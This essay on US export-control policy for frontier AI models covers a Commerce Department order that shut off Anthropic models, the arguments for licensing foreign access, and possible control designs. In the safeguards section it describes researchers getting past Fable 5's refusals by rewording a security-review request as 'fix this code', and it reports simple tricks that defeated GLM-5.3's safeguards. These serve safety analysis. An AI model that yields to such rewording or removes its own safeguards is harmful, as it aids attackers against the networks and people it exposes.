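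Legion would have had a difficult case. The order bound Anthropic, and the government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost the model because Anthropic chose to switch it off for everyone. Legion had a more direct complaint about its Canadian employees. Because ECRA limits court review, Legion also had to show that the department had exceeded its powers altogether, though BIS's letters on cloud services would have helped it on that point.

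Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of this. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, evidence or process. An order that lasts 18 days is hard to test in court, and the department can avoid a ruling on the next one by withdrawing it too.

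### The order as a precedent

The episode settled very little in law. The Commerce Department asserted that access to a hosted model can be an export, then withdrew the order without defending the claim in court or writing it into a regulation. Its November rule on rented computing power relied on exported chips instead. A developer that receives a similar letter could still make every argument available to Anthropic in June.

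The order showed that one letter can take a frontier model off the market within five hours. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it, because otherwise it would have risked prosecution over each foreign user while a court decided. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward, given that President Trump's executive order of 2 June only invites developers to share new models before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

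One person told Axios that this amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", but it was less orderly. Under a licensing regime, applicants know which products need a licence and what they must show to get one. An official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but the department published no test for that level.

Other developers may already be adjusting. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI made this decision two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor that refused, though it might have agreed anyway under the executive order.

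In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to DW. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments. He has no clear power under export law to order a company to submit unreleased models for review, but by threatening a licence requirement he got Anthropic to promise to cooperate on future models.

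## Should foreign access to model capabilities need a licence?

When the Commerce Department issued its June order, Rozenshtein wrote that the deeper question was whether frontier AI should be licensed at all, and that Congress would have to set the standards and the process. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

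Amodei's proposal would restrict a model for Americans too. The argument for licensing only foreign access has more steps:

1. Some models give dangerous abilities to anyone who can query them.
2. Providers' safeguards do not reliably stop people from misusing those abilities.
3. Providers can identify foreign users well enough to apply a licence requirement.
4. Foreigners without a licence cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.
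5. The gain in security is worth more than the licence costs in sales, goodwill and defensive work.

### How dangerous the abilities are

The best evidence concerns hacking. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and the best ones finished the whole attack in six or seven of their ten attempts. In another test, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average.

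These tests favour the attacker. Nobody defends the simulated network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers included a way to complete the attack. The testers had also switched off the American providers' separate safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

Criminals are already attacking targets with weaker models. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that also ran on a DeepSeek model. These cases make the danger hard to dismiss, but they are weak evidence for an American licence because the attackers did not need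 an American model.

Hacking ability is also useful for defence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted partners used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model before Mythos 5, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The danger therefore depends partly on whether defenders get the ability first and how quickly they repair the vulnerabilities they find.

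CAISI's public evidence on biology is weaker. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested several models on sensitive biology questions but scored only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was right. Those scores cannot show how much closer anyone would get to a weapon. A cautious government might still act on weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, because software companies can often repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months and an epidemic can't be undone.

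### What a licence could add to safeguards

CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, describes how researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June. They took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added some deliberate flaws, and asked the model to review it for security problems. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code" instead.

CEPA considers this request harmless, because defenders make it every day and would find a model that refused it much less useful. But the example also supports the case for licensing, because an attacker could type the same words. A filter that checks only the words can't tell the two apart, whereas a licensing officer can ask who they are and why they need the model.

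William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, doubts that the companies can solve the problem themselves. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that there is never a permanent, foolproof technical fix and that people who expect one are deluding themselves.

Imperfect safeguards can still keep out many people. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards on Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple tricks, which never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison needs some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but it suggests that getting past Claude's safeguards takes skill or persistence. People who can do that can probably also borrow an American account. A licence would therefore add most protection against foreign users who can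 get round refusals but struggle to hide their identity, and there may be few of them.

### Telling who is foreign

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect. Officials can check a machine's serial number and visit the factory that bought it, but a chatbot provider has a user's email address, their IP address and a registration form that doesn't ask for nationality. Users can disguise their location with commercial software that costs a few dollars a month.

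R Street goes too far when it concludes that no compliance mechanism exists. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A provider can check the identity of a few thousand companies much as a bank would. Checking hundreds of millions of people would be far harder, and many of them would have to hand over a passport just to get help with homework.

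Even perfect identification might not help much, because nationality is a poor guide to danger, as the law professor Théodore Christakis argues in an opinion article (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). Under the June order, an American cybercriminal could legally keep using the models, but a French or British engineer protecting a hospital could not. American police can arrest an American criminal but can't reach a hacker in Moscow. A defender of the nationality test could cite this as a reason to treat foreigners differently, and it is a good reason for Russia but not for France.

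The test is especially harmful inside the laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent, and say that a ban on foreign nationals keeps most of these companies' engineers from using their own best models. The figure doesn't support "most", because it includes citizens and green-card holders, whom the order did not cover. But a laboratory might still lose many of its staff, and a researcher choosing between San Francisco and London would take the ban into account. BIS could avoid most of this harm by exempting employees, as it largely did for weights in January 2025.

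### How far behind the substitutes are

A licence achieves little if someone who is refused one can download an equally good model. Most of the likely substitutes are Chinese open-weight models. Several testers have estimated how far these trail the best closed models by finding an older closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, both use this method. CAISI's latest published estimate appears in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

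| Open-weight model | Who estimated | Abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, released August 2026 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 months |
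| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ because the testers use different tasks, but none exceeds eight months. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for the open models of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026.

Restricting access to a model may delay the spread of similar capabilities by only a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14 per cent for Mythos. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

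The best closed models had improved by then. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. So at any given time, a foreigner without a licence can't get a model as good as the best closed ones, but the restriction on any particular model stops being useful after about six months.

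Two recent developments might lengthen that period. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent chips and to distill American models. Chinese developers are also becoming less open. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made theirs less capable of offensive hacking, after the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of such technology. If this continues, a foreigner refused an American model will have fewer good alternatives. But the Chinese government can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

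### The precedent of encryption

Reinsch lists several technologies where strict American controls encouraged other countries to develop alternatives and buyers to switch suppliers. They include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Encryption is the closest to AI because it also travels over the internet.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American companies could sell strong encryption freely at home, but for much of the decade they generally could not export mass-market products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined person with several computers to try them all. Netscape therefore offered Americans a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else a weaker version. In 1995 a French researcher took about eight days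 to break a message encrypted with the export version.

Foreign companies sold strong encryption of their own, and in January 2000 the US government lifted most of the restrictions. But in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many websites, including American ones, use the weak keys originally meant for export. Offering foreigners a deliberately weaker model might also harm Americans. For example, an American hospital might rely on software that a Canadian company had written with that model.

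The comparison with encryption is unfair to licensing in two respects. A provider can switch off a hosted model, but nobody could take back a small encryption program once its authors had posted it online or printed it in a book. Foreign competitors also face a much higher barrier, because a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips to train and many to run, while a competent programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics and run it on any home computer.

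Open-weight models weaken both of these distinctions, because people can copy them as freely as encryption software and rent chips to run them. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the older American models it tested.

The encryption precedent supports a control with an end date. The encryption rules did the most harm in their later years, when they still burdened American companies even though foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. BIS tried to avoid this in January 2025 by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. A licence requirement for access could likewise lapse when independent testers find that an open model has similar abilities.

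### Allies, defenders and the American lead

European politicians reacted angrily to the June shutdown. According to Christakis, Jordan Bardella on the French far right called it a reminder that AI was a matter of national sovereignty, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left talked of "a digital colony of the U.S." A spokesman for the European Commission said the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Christakis thinks the shutdown was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost access to the models too. He warns that Europeans who say they're better off without such models would leave their banks and hospitals less well defended.

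Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want the United States to keep its models open to the world and regulate AI at home, offer some evidence that customers are not just angry but leaving. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

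Most of that rise can't be due to the June order, because the rise began more than a year earlier and Chinese models are much cheaper. Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat Z.AI's release of GLM-5.2 a few days after the order as a response to it. Z.AI may have timed or advertised the release with the order in mind, but it must have started training the model long before the order. Their argument is more convincing as a forecast. Customers already moving to cheaper models now have another reason to switch, and American providers have less market power to lose.

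The order also hurt people who were using the models for defence. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders have four months, an 18-day shutdown uses up about a seventh of that time. Foreign defenders can also protect Americans, because British and American banks often run the same software, and a flaw found in London can be fixed in New York.

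Advocates of tighter control reply that these losses are worth accepting if they preserve the American lead. Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development to make it safer only if they are far enough ahead of China, so they should keep the lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, supporters can justify almost any restriction, since each adds at least a little to the lead.

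Licensing access would also probably add little. Chinese developers already get American models' answers through false accounts, which a licence requirement would not stop by itself. Chip controls and defences against copying seem to do more. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July that the gap had narrowed despite years of chip controls, and measurements at the time supported them. Signs that it may be widening again appeared after the government and the companies tightened chip controls and defences against copying, without any licensing of access to models.

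Reinsch thinks both sides are wrong, because hawks ignore the harm that over-control does to American industry and their opponents ignore how much technology will leak to China and Russia. He thinks the United States does best by "running faster" than its rivals. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what an official should do about a model that can break into banks today.

### Five ways to control access

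The government could control access in several ways, some of which it already uses.

| Design | What triggers it | Who is covered | Who checks | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use controls alone | Knowledge of weapons or military-intelligence work | Customers doing that work | The provider | Very little |
| Voluntary review before release | The developer's decision to take part | Everyone, because the model is not out yet | Government testers | Up to 30 days |
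| Licence for restricted-country companies | The customer's headquarters or ultimate parent | Companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed places | The provider | Business with those companies |
| Published list entry | The model's score on set tests | All foreign users, or those in chosen countries | Testers measure the model and BIS decides on licences | Foreign sales, and some foreign defenders |
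| Trusted-partner access | A version with unusually strong abilities or few safeguards | Everyone not on an approved list, including Americans | The provider, sometimes with the government | Access for small or unknown users |

Suppose two new models come out. One gives expert help with making dangerous pathogens, and the other can break into well-defended networks.

**End-use controls** already apply to both models, but they depend on what the provider knows, so a careful user of the biology model would escape them. They have a bigger gap for the hacking model because they don't cover ordinary crime. A provider that knowingly helped a ransomware gang might break other laws, but the gang's crimes would not by themselves trigger an export licence requirement.

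**The voluntary review** in President Trump's June executive order gives the government 30 days to examine a frontier model for hacking risks before release. R Street says the administration had planned 90 days but shortened the period after industry leaders complained. A review helps most if government testers know things the developer doesn't, which is likely for both models. But it can miss problems. CEPA notes that American and British testers both examined Fable 5 before its release, and researchers found a way past the safeguards within days.

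A review also gives the government no power to act on what it finds. R Street says the order "explicitly bars" any mandatory licensing, while Graylin and Rosenwasser say only that it "disclaims" licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's June letter imposed a licence requirement under another law. The department was free to do this if the order only declines to create such a requirement, but the letter contradicted the President's own instructions if the order forbids one.

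**A licence requirement for companies headquartered in restricted countries**, such as China, would be the easiest option to administer and would place almost no burden on American allies. It would do little about the biology model, because it would not cover terrorist groups or lone scientists. It would help somewhat more with the hacking model, by ending open sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese technology companies. But any company that wanted the model for an attack could still get it through a reseller, and Chinese companies with harmless uses, such as a retailer running a chatbot, would lose access.

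**A published list entry** would tell developers in advance which models need a licence. BIS already has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Entries in this category expire after a year unless BIS renews or replaces them. In January 2020 BIS used it for certain software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The time limit suits AI models because open models catch up quickly.

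The entry would need a measure of ability, and China's recent attempt shows how hard it is to choose one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines a draft that China's commerce ministry published in October, which would require a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the threshold BIS had used in January 2025.
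- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world in public evaluations.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold. A developer could stay just under the second by designing a slightly smaller model. The ranking comes closest to measuring ability, but the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the ranking covers things as different as overall performance, number of uses and training efficiency.

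An American entry could use a specific test instead. For the hacking model, BIS might require a licence if the model finished The Last Ones in at least six of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached that threshold, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded once. But ten attempts are too few to be fair. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would score six or more in about 38 per cent of such tests, so whether it needed a licence would depend on chance. A hundred attempts would be much more reliable. For the biology model, CAISI would need to test whether the answers are correct and useful, and might have to keep the details secret, which would reduce the benefit of a published rule.

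Officials would also have to decide whether to test models with or without the providers' separate safeguards. CAISI switches these off when it measures American models. Under that method, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, would both need a licence, although the public could do much less harm with Fable 5. Testing each product as customers receive it would be fairer and reward providers for good safeguards, but officials would have to repeat the test whenever somebody found a new way past those safeguards.

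A list entry alone would not cover queries. BIS would also need either the power in the House's Remote Access Security Act or a ruling that a query is an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's draft rules would count installing a covered model abroad as an export, but would not count letting foreigners use it through apps, websites and online services. The American rule of January 2025 made much the same distinction.

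**Trusted-partner access** fits both models best. Banks, hospitals, power companies and maintainers of important software could use the hacking model, and vaccine laboratories and public health agencies could use the biology model. Everyone else, American or foreign, would get a version with stronger safeguards. The provider would have to check thousands of organisations instead of millions of people, and it would consider what they do as well as where they come from. This avoids the main fault of the June order, because a French hospital could qualify and an American criminal would have trouble doing so.

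Small security firms and independent researchers find many important flaws, but they are the least likely to have the contacts or paperwork to get on a list of approved users. Vetting can also fail, as officials feared it had with the South Korean telecoms company that Anthropic added to its programme. If the government can change the list at will, as Lutnick reserved the right to do in June, it can reward its friends. A fair system would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions, a way to appeal, and a rule that ends the restriction once open models have caught up.

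At present, trusted access depends largely on each company's willingness to restrict its best product, and a company losing customers may be tempted to stop. Export law could require these restrictions only for foreign users. Christakis looked for another power that would cover Americans and found nothing clear. Emergency economic powers require a largely foreign threat, the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping a release, and no agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against an unsafe drug. Applying the same rule to American and French users of the hacking model would require a new law.
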